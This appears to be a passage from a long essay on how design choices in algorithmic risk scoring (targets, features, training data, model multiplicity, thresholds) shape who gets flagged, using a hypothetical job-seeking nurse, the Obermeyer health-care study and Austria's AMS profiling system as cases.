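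A life insurer can manage without true risks. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an insurer who asks only for a client's age will calculate a different risk from one who groups the same client with other men. Either insurer can stay solvent if its predictions are calibrated for the people it insures, because it needs to know how many of them will die, not which ones. If two insurers merged and found that their models disagreed about many clients, it would be sensible to reconcile the models. A client has more reason than the insurer to ask why it chose one class over another, because the client's premium depends on that choice.

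The nurse is in a worse position than either. She has one search for work, and perhaps nobody in the records shares her whole history. Roth and colleagues discuss a man they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom the reconciled models still disagree. They can't tell him his true probability. They suggest that an agency could send cases like his to a panel of experts, or use whichever score suits each person best, because there are so few of them. That would protect the nurse, provided that the models disagree about her. If both models leave out the same fact about her, they may agree and both be misleading.

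Höltgen thinks good calibration in the past still gives some reason to trust a single prediction, though a weak one when the stakes are high and there are few such decisions. Barreñada and colleagues reach a similar view about medicine, after finding that models with similar overall performance could give the same patient very different risks. They think a model can be worth using because it improves decisions across all patients, and that doctors should tell each patient how uncertain their own risk estimate is.

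### How much depends on whether true risk exists

The objection to hidden choices would still hold even if Höltgen and Williamson were wrong about true risk. If the nurse had a true chance of finding work, she would have a different one for each possible target, and none of them would determine how many coaching places the agency should pay for. Somebody would still have to choose the target and the threshold. A low test error also wouldn't show that her score was close to the truth. Expected error is the sum of the score's distance from the true value and the unpredictability of the outcome, and the test measures only the total. An average error of 0.22 could come from a perfect model of people who are hard to predict, or from a poor model of people who are easier to predict.

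The critics' argument therefore depends only on the claim that nobody can check an individual score against a true value, which Roth and colleagues accept. This claim also holds if the world is deterministic, in which case her true chance is 0 or 100% and a score of 41% is far from both.

The stronger claim, that there is no true distribution, matters more in arguments about fairness. Researchers often treat the true distribution as the most accurate model possible, so any change made for fairness seems to reduce accuracy. If there is no such distribution, researchers have to test whether fairness reduces accuracy in particular models. Höltgen and Williamson cite studies in which builders could often make a model less discriminatory without making it less accurate.

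Some models are still better than others. Scores based on registration numbers would fail a test on next year's job seekers, and the corrected Model A is better than the original. Some reference classes are also better than others. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, who was walking through his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, but all the attendants wore uniforms. We can see that she should have grouped people by uniform instead of race without knowing Franklin's true probability of being an attendant.

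Evidence can rule out bad models in this way and still leave several, and the tests also involve choices. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) criticises the common claim that if scores are calibrated within each group, such as each racial group, a given score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a model can be calibrated for one but not another. Model A was calibrated overall, but its predictions were 20 points too high for nurses with a long gap. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because the people any other model got wrong also form a group. An agency that reports calibration by sex and age has decided that errors matter most in those groups, and the nurse might have preferred it to check people returning from years of caring.

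## How does the choice of data change the score?

Scores can be calibrated for every group an agency checks and still mislead if the target is a poor stand-in for what the agency cares about. In the best-known example, American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the software is meant to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

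The researchers had the software's inputs and knew its target, which is unusual for outsiders. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. It did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were more severe.

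This happens because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. The difference is $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will make Black patients look healthier than they are.

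To test how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own. All three used the same features, again without race, and learned from the same random two-thirds of the data. One predicted total costs, one predicted only the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the 3% of the remaining patients whom each model scored highest.

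| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, although all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. The paper also reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this came from a simulation that kept the original scores. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

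Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. Using this target with the same features and training process reduced one measure of the bias by 84%.

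Detecting a poor target may also take fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that could identify the least biased of the same three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients. But the method can only compare outcomes that somebody has already recorded.

### What a target stands for

Choosing cost made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten widely used products of this kind by how well they predicted cost. But it was a mistake to treat predicted cost as a measure of need.

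Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain such mistakes with the social science idea of a construct, which is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as need for care or socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer it from something they can observe, and this takes assumptions about how the two are related. Using income to measure socioeconomic status, for example, leaves out wealth, education and occupation. Many American school districts infer how good a teacher is from changes in pupils' test scores. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants, counts someone as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years, but an arrest depends on where the police look as well as on what the person does.

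Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms researchers blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between the concept a system is meant to measure and what it actually measures. People overlook the mismatch when they use the same word for both. For example, when a hospital calls predicted cost "risk", people are less likely to ask whether it means the risk of illness or of expense.

Measurement can also go wrong when the quantity is easy to observe. Jacobs and Wallach describe a problem that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up wages over a rolling month that started on the date of the claim. Somebody paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The records of both payments were correct, and the error came from the choice of period.

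In the nurse's case, the construct might be her need for help, which four weeks of agency shifts may not end. Better measures are also incomplete. The count of chronic conditions comes from medical records, so it probably misses some illness among people who seldom see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues also examined laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, but a patient has to get to a clinic for a blood test.

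### Which attributes to include

Agencies often assume that adding a feature can only improve a score. The most disputed features are sex and race. Leaving them out, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is often criticized because other features can still reveal a person's sex or race and because the model may become less accurate for everyone. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, tested how much leaving out such features reduces accuracy.

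They used two American census datasets, one on income and one on employment, and a Swiss dataset of 69,372 job seekers. For each dataset they trained pairs of models on the same records, one with a protected attribute (sex, race or citizenship) and one without it. They measured the gap between the two groups in how often the model predicted a yes, for example that a person earns at least $50,000. Leaving the attribute out cut this gap by 15% to 80%, depending on the dataset, the attribute and the type of model. Accuracy never fell by 1% or more, and it sometimes rose.

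A small example from Höltgen and Oliver shows how the choice of data can change predictions. They trained a logistic regression to predict high incomes in New York from education and sex alone. Men needed an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification, for the model to predict a high income, while women needed a master's. The model predicted high incomes for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. When sex was removed, the education requirement became the same for everyone, and those shares changed to 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

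The large gap comes partly from how logistic regression works. The model subtracts the same amount from every woman's sum before converting it into a probability. If that amount is 0.75, a woman gets 90% when an otherwise identical man gets 95%, and 50% when he gets 68%. A penalty that fits the average difference between men and women therefore has its greatest effect near the threshold, where it changes the most decisions.

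Accuracy hardly changes because predictions near the threshold are almost as likely to be wrong as right. If 52 of 100 similar people earn over $50,000, predicting that they all do is right 52 times and predicting that none do is right 48 times, so a model can reverse its prediction for all 100 and lose only four correct predictions. Many such reversals can greatly change the outcome for one group while overall accuracy stays nearly the same.

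Neither New York model is obviously the right one. The model that left out sex predicted high incomes for more women than men, although in the national data men are 15 percentage points more likely to earn that much. This mismatch might be a problem for somebody describing incomes but not for somebody choosing whom to lend to.

Höltgen and Oliver also tried a rule modelled on Austria's, which withholds costly training from job seekers whose predicted chance of finding enough work is below 25%. When they used gradient boosting on the Swiss records, 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men fell below that threshold with sex included, compared with 6.1% and 4.5% without it. Removing sex lowered the model's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, from 0.700 to 0.697. Logistic regression produced a smaller gap, with 2.2% of women and 1.6% of men below the threshold when sex was included, and 2.0%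 and 1.7% when it was not.

This result is good for women only because people with low scores don't get the training. The nurse's agency coaches its lowest-scoring quarter, so raising women's scores there would take coaching away from some of them. Höltgen and Oliver advise agencies to build versions with and without attributes like sex, and to give a clear reason for including them. They do not recommend leaving such attributes out by default.

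### What the records leave out

An agency can add or remove a column for sex, but it has no column for the years the nurse spent caring for her father. Höltgen and Williamson quote a 2019 article by Selbst and colleagues, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, on how builders' abstractions often arise without a deliberate choice, "as accidents of opportunity and access to data". An employment service holds dates and job codes because it needed them to pay benefits, so those become the features.

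Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose a way to measure what gets left out. They would ask each person, or someone who knows the person well, such as a caseworker, which facts are relevant to the decision. The builders would then choose one set of features for everyone and calculate how much of each person's list it covers. The nurse would list her father, and the agency could tell her that its model did not include him.

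The researchers have so far tried this only on invented data. They generated 400 people with 570 features, of which 150 were shared by most people, 120 belonged to one of four groups, and 300 were rare, often applying to only one or two people. A model can learn little from a feature that hardly anyone has, so they dropped those that fewer than 2% of people reported. This left the largest group with 93.5% of the features its members had listed, and the smallest group, 22 people, with 70.8%. Only one of the 300 rare features remained. Of 100 new people, 79 listed a feature that nobody in the training population had mentioned.

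The researchers built the small groups to have unusual features, so the gap between the groups partly reflects that choice. The gap did not show up in accuracy, though. The model was correct for 72.7% of the smallest group, the same share as for everyone. With only 22 people in that group, this could easily be luck. It could also mean that the missing features did not matter much for the prediction. Only a study of real people could tell us which.

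### Which people and years to learn from

The agency also has to choose whose records to train the model on. Höltgen and Williamson tested how much this choice matters by changing only the training data. They used census records from the four largest American states to predict whether people had a high income. In each pair of models, one was trained on records from 2017 and the other on those same records plus records from 2014 to 2016. Both then made predictions for people surveyed in 2018.

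The two were about equally accurate. But about 10% of people got predictions that differed by at least 10% with the carefully tuned gradient-boosting models, which offered the best compromise between accuracy and detail. The share was higher in smaller states and lower for models that divided people into coarser groups, but those models were less accurate.

Some of this difference may not come from the choice of years. The model trained on four years also had far more records, and even two models trained on different random samples from a single year would disagree about some people. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. For someone near a threshold, the cause hardly matters, because either way her result depends on which records the builders happened to use.

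### Why accuracy tests don't settle the matter

In the table of health models, each model did best on its own target. The cost model's top group accounted for the largest share of costs, and the illness model's top group accounted for the largest share of chronic conditions. A hospital that tested the models on cost would choose the cost model and could use the figures to justify its choice.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had too many applicants in the 1980s and developed a program to sort them, using its own past admission files as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had. If the school had tested the program against more of its old files, the program would have scored well, because the test would have measured how closely it matched the earlier selectors' decisions.

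Tests also reuse the model's own features, and Elstner and Potthast argue that a characteristic the model leaves out can therefore never count against it. They call this the circular validation problem. Their claim is slightly too strong, because if people returning from years of caring for others often get the wrong score, those errors still add to the total. But the builders will probably attribute them to chance.

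Even when no data are missing, testing can fail to show which training population to use. Höltgen and Williamson's two income models were about equally accurate on 2018 data, yet the choice between them changed many people's predictions. Testing on another year might show a difference in accuracy, but the builders would then have to explain why that year resembled the future better than 2018 did.

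### Would more data make the choices matter less?

Many people who work with data would say that these problems will shrink as agencies collect more records and more detail, and for some choices they are right. In Elstner and Potthast's invented population, a model with ten features was right 51.8% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With 95 features it was right 67.0% of the time, and with 236 it was right 71.7% of the time. Using all 539 features that anyone in the training data had reported lowered accuracy to 68.8%, though with so few people that drop could be chance. Rare features are hard to use mainly because few people have them. A feature shared by two per cent of people appears in only eight people out of 400, but in 4,000 out of 200,000 job seekers, which is plenty to learn from. If the nurse's agency began to record years spent caring, it could learn from a large file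 how people who had spent time caring fare.

More records also help with errors in the target, provided the errors are random. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. If someone measures a person repeatedly with a ruler, the small mistakes cancel out and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, both sexes exaggerate their height, men more than women, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise figure that is too high.

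The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose each recorded outcome is the thing the agency cares about plus an error. With squared error as the loss, the best score for people with the same features is

$$\text{average true outcome} + \text{average error}.$$

More records let the model estimate this sum more exactly, but they can't separate its two parts. If the errors average zero for every combination of features, the score approaches what the agency wants. In the health programme the errors did not average zero, because Black patients' costs understated their needs by more than White patients' costs did. The manufacturer found the same bias in millions of records.

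When the target is flawed, adding features can do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the health programme and examines how the choice of features affects which patients a hospital identifies. Imagine 200 equally ill patients who all need $10,000 of care. Half live near the hospital and receive it, and half live far away and receive only $6,000 worth. A model without data on where they live predicts $8,000 for everyone, so they all rank equally for a place in the programme. When the builders add distance, the model predicts $10,000 for the near patients and $6,000 for the far ones. Its cost predictions are now perfect, but the far patients, who already get too little care, rank lower for a place.

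Höltgen and Oliver found that leaving out sex or race reduced the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy, even in census datasets of 1.4 to 3.2 million records.

Using more data usually means using older data. When Höltgen and Williamson trained models on 2014 incomes and tested them on each later year, accuracy fell every year. An agency that goes back further to find more people like the nurse may therefore get less accurate scores for everyone else.

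## How much do tuning and model selection change who is flagged?

After an agency has chosen its target, features and training population, it still has to tune its models and pick one to release. Two models can do equally well in tests but flag different people. For example, an agency might have ten job seekers, numbered 1 to 10, of whom the first four will still be out of work in six months. It wants to coach those four and has two models to choose from.

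| | Flagged for coaching | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Misses 4, flags 5 needlessly | 80% |
| Model B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | Misses 3, flags 6 needlessly | 80% |

Each model is wrong about two people, with no overlap, so they disagree about four of the ten. The agency has no reason to prefer either model based on the test, but job seeker 3 gets coaching only if the agency releases Model A, and job seeker 4 only if it releases Model B.

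Researchers call it model multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate on average but disagree about particular people. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Breiman was mainly worried about explanations. If several models fit the data equally well but suggest different reasons for the pattern, nobody should treat one of them as the true account.

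### Counting the people affected

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) compares a baseline model, the one a builder would normally release, with every competing model whose error rate is no more than a small tolerance ε above the baseline's. It defines discrepancy as the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the builder swapped the baseline for a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor.

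If Model A is the baseline and Model B its only competitor, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 40%. A third model, Model C, flags people 2, 3, 4 and 7. It is also 80% accurate and disagrees with Model A about four people. Adding it leaves discrepancy at 40% but raises ambiguity to 60%, because six of the ten people now have a result that depends on which model the agency chooses.

There is a limit to discrepancy. When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree about more people than they get wrong between them. If the baseline's error rate is *R*, then

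$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2R + \varepsilon.$$

Models A and B reach this limit. The limit also means that models can disagree most where outcomes are hard to predict, as people's futures usually are. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and four models, each of which predicts 75 correctly. Any two of the models disagree about 50 cases, and all four agree on none.

They also measured disagreement in records of American defendants whom COMPAS had scored. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44%, at least one such model gave a different prediction from the best one, though no single model did so for all of them. Both figures are worst cases, because the researchers used an optimisation program to find the models that disagreed most with the best one. A builder who picked a second model in the ordinary way would probably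 change fewer predictions. But the search covered only simple models that add up weighted features, and a wider search could find more disagreement.

Comparing models only by their yes-or-no predictions can also miss disagreement between their scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) illustrates this with 400 invented cases and two models that make the same yes-or-no prediction about every one. The models' average losses are close, at 0.41 and 0.42. For one case, the first model gives a risk of 9.3% and the second gives 40.0%. Neither model flags that case at a 50% threshold, but at 25% only the second would.

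Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest scores that any competing model gives a person, which they call the viable prediction range. Suppose that the nurse's competing models give her scores from 33% to 52%. Her adviser sees only 41% and can't tell that an equally good model could have given her 33% or 52%. The agency has to decide how large a difference matters. If it chooses ten points, she counts towards ambiguity, because 52% is eleven points above her score, but she doesn't if it chooses fifteen.

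Models can disagree about a person even when nobody changes a setting. Cooper and colleagues (2024) retrain the same kind of model on different samples of the same size and measure how often two of the resulting models agree about a person, which they call self-consistency. Suppose the nurse's agency retrains its model ten times, and seven versions leave her off the coaching list while three put her on it. Of the 45 possible pairs of versions, 24 agree about her, so her self-consistency is 53%. This kind of test could also distinguish the two causes that Höltgen and Williamson did not separate when they compared models trained on one year and on four. A builder could first measure how much models trained on equal-sized samples from a single year disagree, then measure how much more they disagree when the years change.

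*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about how well a system performs for specific individuals, and that measures like these would supply that information.

### Which German job seekers made the list

The German study of job seekers used ordinary models instead of searching for worst cases, so it is closer to what an agency would do. Bach and colleagues compared the lists of spells that their models flagged as high-risk using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of spells on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

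The two most similar models were the random forest and the gradient-boosting model. When each flagged the riskiest 10% of spells, the similarity was 65.1%. The lists are equally long, so they shared about 79% of their entries. Switching from one model to the other would have replaced the remaining 21%, or roughly 1,900 of the 8,971 spells on the list. The records are a 2% sample, so across Germany that would be something like 95,000 spells of unemployment in one year. When each model flagged the riskiest 25%, the similarity was 81.4% and the lists shared about 90% of their entries.

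Plain logistic regression and a version with a penalty on large weights were less similar, at about 54% at both cut-offs. This is weaker evidence of multiplicity because the plain version was also a worse model. Its ROC-AUC when tested on the 2015 spells was 0.715, compared with 0.761 for the penalised version, 0.764 for the random forest and 0.774 for gradient boosting.

The models also flagged different kinds of people. At the 10% cut-off, plain logistic regression favoured older job seekers the most. The penalised version picked people who were younger and had earned less in their last job than those picked by the two tree-based models. Gradient boosting picked people who had spent more time in work than those the random forest picked. Bach and colleagues suggest that the better models found different parts of the same large group of true long-term cases. Even the best model missed most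 of these cases at this cut-off, which left many for another model to find.

In *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) used the same records to train 16 models, varying the method, the years of training data and whether the features included gender and nationality. They then applied three rules to each model's scores: the same two high-risk cut-offs, and a third, similar to the approach planned in Austria, that flags the middle 50%.

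In the records, German and non-German job seekers became long-term unemployed at similar rates. But the models flagged non-Germans less often than Germans under the two high-risk rules, and considerably more often under the middle rule. The high-risk rules also missed more of the non-Germans who became long-term unemployed. Whether non-Germans had a better or worse chance of support than Germans therefore depended on a rule chosen after the models were finished.

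Kern and colleagues list 13 design decisions in their study. They tried alternatives for four, partly varied two more, and used a single option for the other seven, including the definition of the outcome, the handling of missing data and the tuning strategy. Varying the first four gave 48 different sets of flagged people. If they had also tried one alternative for each of the other seven, there would have been 6,144.

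### Trying every combination

In psychology, a multiverse analysis repeats a study under every plausible combination of the researchers' choices and reports all the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted this method to predictive systems in *One Model Many Scores*. They used American census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions, such as whether to group ages into bands, which model type to use and where to put the cut-off, which gave 61,440 combinations.

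For each combination, they measured how unequally the model's errors fell on different racial groups. They took the largest gap between any two groups, either in the share of insured people the model correctly identified or in the share of uninsured people it wrongly counted as insured. The gap can run from 0 (no difference) to 1, and the 61,440 results covered that whole range. A model's overall performance was only weakly related to its gap.

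The decision that mattered most was how to divide the records into training and test data, which few outsiders would think to ask about. Builders can do this purely at random, or make sure that both parts contain the same proportions of certain groups or outcomes. This choice alone accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the gap, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31%. The cut-off by itself accounted for 8%.

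Simson and colleagues then evaluated each finished model in 28 different ways, for example by comparing white people with everyone else instead of comparing each group separately, or by testing only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the gap varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One fairly typical model had a gap of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another. A company could choose an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair, which Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking.

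These figures probably overstate the differences among models that an agency would seriously consider. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, so many of the combinations were poor. The two smallest racial groups together made up only a third of one per cent of the records, and a few errors in a group that small can greatly change the largest gap. Simson and colleagues strongly advise against some of the options they tested, such as leaving small groups out. The analysis also measures gaps between groups, not how many individuals would get a different result.

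### Using a language model as the scorer

An agency could skip most of this work and ask a general-purpose language model to estimate the nurse's chances from her file, but it would still have to make choices like those in tuning. Someone has to choose the model and version, and write the prompt, which is the instructions that go in with the file. That person also has to decide whether to ask for a percentage or a category, which details to put first, and whether to include examples of past job seekers.

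The agency could measure ambiguity and discrepancy here too. It could write twenty reasonable prompts, keep those that perform about equally well on past job seekers whose outcomes it knows, and count how many people move on or off the coaching list when the prompt changes. It could do the same with two versions of the model, or with repeated runs of one prompt.

The checking is more urgent if an outside company supplies the language model, because a new version can change the nurse's score without any decision by the agency. The agency's own gradient-boosting model stays the same until somebody there retrains it. An agency that tested only the old version of the language model would have no evidence about the new one.

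### Why the data can't set the threshold

Even if every model gave the same scores, the agency would have to decide where to put the threshold. Test results can show what each option would lead to. These are approximate figures for the German gradient-boosting model on the 2016 spells, worked out from its reported precision:

| Spells flagged | Long-term cases found | Long-term cases missed | Flagged needlessly |
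|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 3,340 | 8,170 | 5,630 |
| Riskiest 25% | 6,640 | 4,870 | 15,790 |

Moving from 10% to 25% finds about 3,300 more people who need help and flags about 10,200 more who don't, or roughly three unneeded places for each extra person found. The records can't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in 1953, and Johnson applies it to risk scores. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that seat-belt buckles are sound than that trouser-belt buckles are. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas added that scientists also have to consider how much weight others will give to what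 they say.

Suppose coaching someone who would have found work anyway wastes €1,000, and failing to coach someone who then doesn't find work does harm that the agency values at *H* euros. If the nurse's chance of finding work is 41%, coaching her has an expected loss of 0.41 × €1,000, or €410, and not coaching her has an expected loss of 0.59 × *H*. Coaching is the better choice if *H* is more than about €695.

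The same calculation also works backwards, starting from the agency's threshold of 38%. For someone exactly on the threshold, either decision should have the same expected loss, so 0.38 × 1,000 must equal 0.62 × *H*, which makes *H* about €613. By using this threshold, the agency acts as though overlooking a person who needed help were about three-fifths as bad as wasting a place. Perhaps nobody there believes this, since the threshold came from the number of places the agency could afford. The example also assumes that coaching works equally well for everyone, which a real agency would have to check.

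Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, a study of Austria's system, that an agency trying to save money will worry most about giving support to people who don't need it. For job seekers, the worse mistake is being refused support they need. So two people could accept the same scores and test results and still want different thresholds.

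According to Johnson, defenders of value-free prediction can reply that the builder need only report a probability of 41% and leave the decision to someone else. The makers of COMPAS describe their product this way, as information for the first of five steps in managing a case. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting another hypothesis, that this is the right degree of confidence, and that this hypothesis can also be mistaken. His opponents say that stating a degree of confidence doesn't mean accepting a hypothesis. Johnson thinks they may be able to save a small part of the ideal of value-free prediction, but only by making the software much less useful.

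In the nurse's case, the reply changes who makes the judgement but doesn't remove it, because the agency needs some rule for handing out coaching places. Multiplicity also makes Rudner's answer stronger here than it is in the abstract. If equally good models put her anywhere from 33% to 52%, whoever chose the one that gives 41% has already influenced the decision.

### Does the disagreement affect only borderline cases?

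A defender of scoring can accept all this and still argue that it matters little, because models mostly disagree about people near the cut-off, who could reasonably have been flagged or not. The defender can add that an agency could remove this disagreement by averaging several models.

The best support for the first part comes from Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models, each a simple points system, with similar error rates and similar gaps between groups on the training data, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, although the models often gave the same feature very different weights. If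 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, which is typical of this task, two picked at random could in theory agree as little as 54% of the time.

The 78 models agreed so often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo think this may be partly because of the extra conditions they imposed. For example, a worse record could never lower anyone's risk score, and evidence of rehabilitation could never raise it. Earlier studies that found more disagreement had required only that models be accurate. This suggests that an agency could reduce multiplicity by stating in advance what conditions a reasonable model must meet.

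The disagreements were mostly about people close to the boundary, as the defender says. But for about 30% of those released, or some 560 people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others. That is a large group, and for its members the choice of model could decide the result. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found more disagreement about members of minority groups, and about unusual people who are also near the boundary. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats both patterns as established. We should expect models to disagree about people like the nurse, who has an uncommon history and is three points from the threshold.

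If the nurse's score varies only because each retraining uses a different random sample, the average over many retrainings will vary much less than the score from any one of them. But an average also depends on which models go into it. Suppose gradient boosting gives her 41%, a random forest 40% and logistic regression 36%. The average is 39%, and she gets no coaching. If the builders had replaced the random forest with a penalised logistic regression that gives 35%, the average would be 37.3% and she would get coaching. Averaging models also makes a score harder to explain.

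Singh and Castillo compared averaging with other ways to settle disagreements between models, including picking a model at random for each person and giving each person the lowest risk score from any model. The lowest-score rule had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders classified correctly. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for their basic points models, but missed 31.1% of those who did, compared with 17.0%. Taking the lowest score probably helped partly because the models tended to overestimate risk, as their training data included recent reoffenders but no recent non-reoffenders.

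Singh and Castillo defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Like the choice of a threshold, this is a judgement about which error is worse. The principle suits prisons better than employment agencies, because a high risk score in a prison can lead to someone losing their freedom. In an employment agency, where a flag brings help, the equivalent rule would be to coach anyone flagged by at least one model. The nurse would benefit, but the agency would need more coaching places than it has.

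Kaiser and colleagues tested another response, sending uncertain cases to a caseworker. The fewer job seekers the software classified, the more accurate its classifications were. Non-German job seekers fell into the uncertain group at different rates from Germans, so a caseworker's judgement would matter more for some groups than for others.

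## What choices lay behind two government scores?

A research team can train thousands of models and report on all of them, but a public agency has to pick one design and act on it. Two agencies did this publicly enough that outsiders can trace many of their choices. Austria's employment service, the AMS, announced a score for job seekers in 2018. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has scored reports of suspected child neglect since 2016.

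### Austria's three groups

The AMS wanted to spend its training budget where it would do the most good, and hired the company Synthesis to estimate each job seeker's "integration chance". *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the design from policy papers, the company's two reports and the agency's answers to official inquiries. Each job seeker would get two scores, one estimating the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the other the chance of at least 180 days within two years.

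| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 66% on the seven-month target | Less, because they will probably find work anyway |
| B | Everyone else | Most of the expensive programmes |
| C | 25% or below on the two-year target | Less from the AMS, plus supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS justified giving less to groups A and C by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the prospects of either. The scores can't confirm this claim about training, because they estimate who will find work, not who will find work because of a course.

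Suppose the nurse had registered in Austria and scored 41% on the seven-month target. She would have been in group B, first in line for training, unless her two-year score was 25% or below. The agency that coaches its lowest-scoring quarter turned her down with the same 41% score.

The three groups came from 96 models, one for each combination of two targets, four populations and 12 points in a person's unemployment. The AMS divided job seekers into people with a complete four-year work record, people with a fragmented one, people with a "migration background", and young adults. It planned to score them at the start of their unemployment, every three months up to two years, and then at 30, 36 and 48 months. When Allhutter and colleagues wrote, the AMS had not explained why it split incomplete records into three populations or how it decided who had a migration background. Its president argued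 that the system could not break anti-discrimination law because it did not use ethnic descent.

The AMS and its contractor gave different reasons for the cut-offs. In its first paper, in October 2018, Synthesis presented them as the calculated values that maximised the sum of two success rates, one for people who found work and one for people who didn't. In 2019 the AMS told the Ombud for Equal Treatment, a public office that deals with discrimination, that it had chosen them so that errors would tend to collect in group B, where a wrongly placed person still gets support. The second reason is kinder to job seekers, but it is also a policy about who should bear the consequences of mistakes, which the first paper had not mentioned. Neither the AMS nor Synthesis explained why the targets ran for seven months and two years, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised them for this.

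### What the Austrian records held

The AMS built the model from existing data, namely what people had told it when they registered and their social security records. The model recorded health as a single yes-or-no feature, "health impairment", so a bad back and a severe depression would look identical. It classed occupations as either production or services. The AMS told the Ombudsman Board that it had left out soft skills because they were "empirically hard to capture", but a person's health is also hard to capture in one yes or no.

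Another feature, care obligations, counted only for women. The president of the AMS defended this by saying that, in the records, caring made little difference to men's prospects. The documentation does not define care obligations, so it is unclear whether the nurse's father would have counted.

The law also allows the AMS to collect data on employers, including how they recruit, but the model used none of it. Apart from one feature for the regional labour market, every feature described the job seeker. If hospitals near the nurse avoid hiring people over 50, that would show up in the model as an effect of her age.

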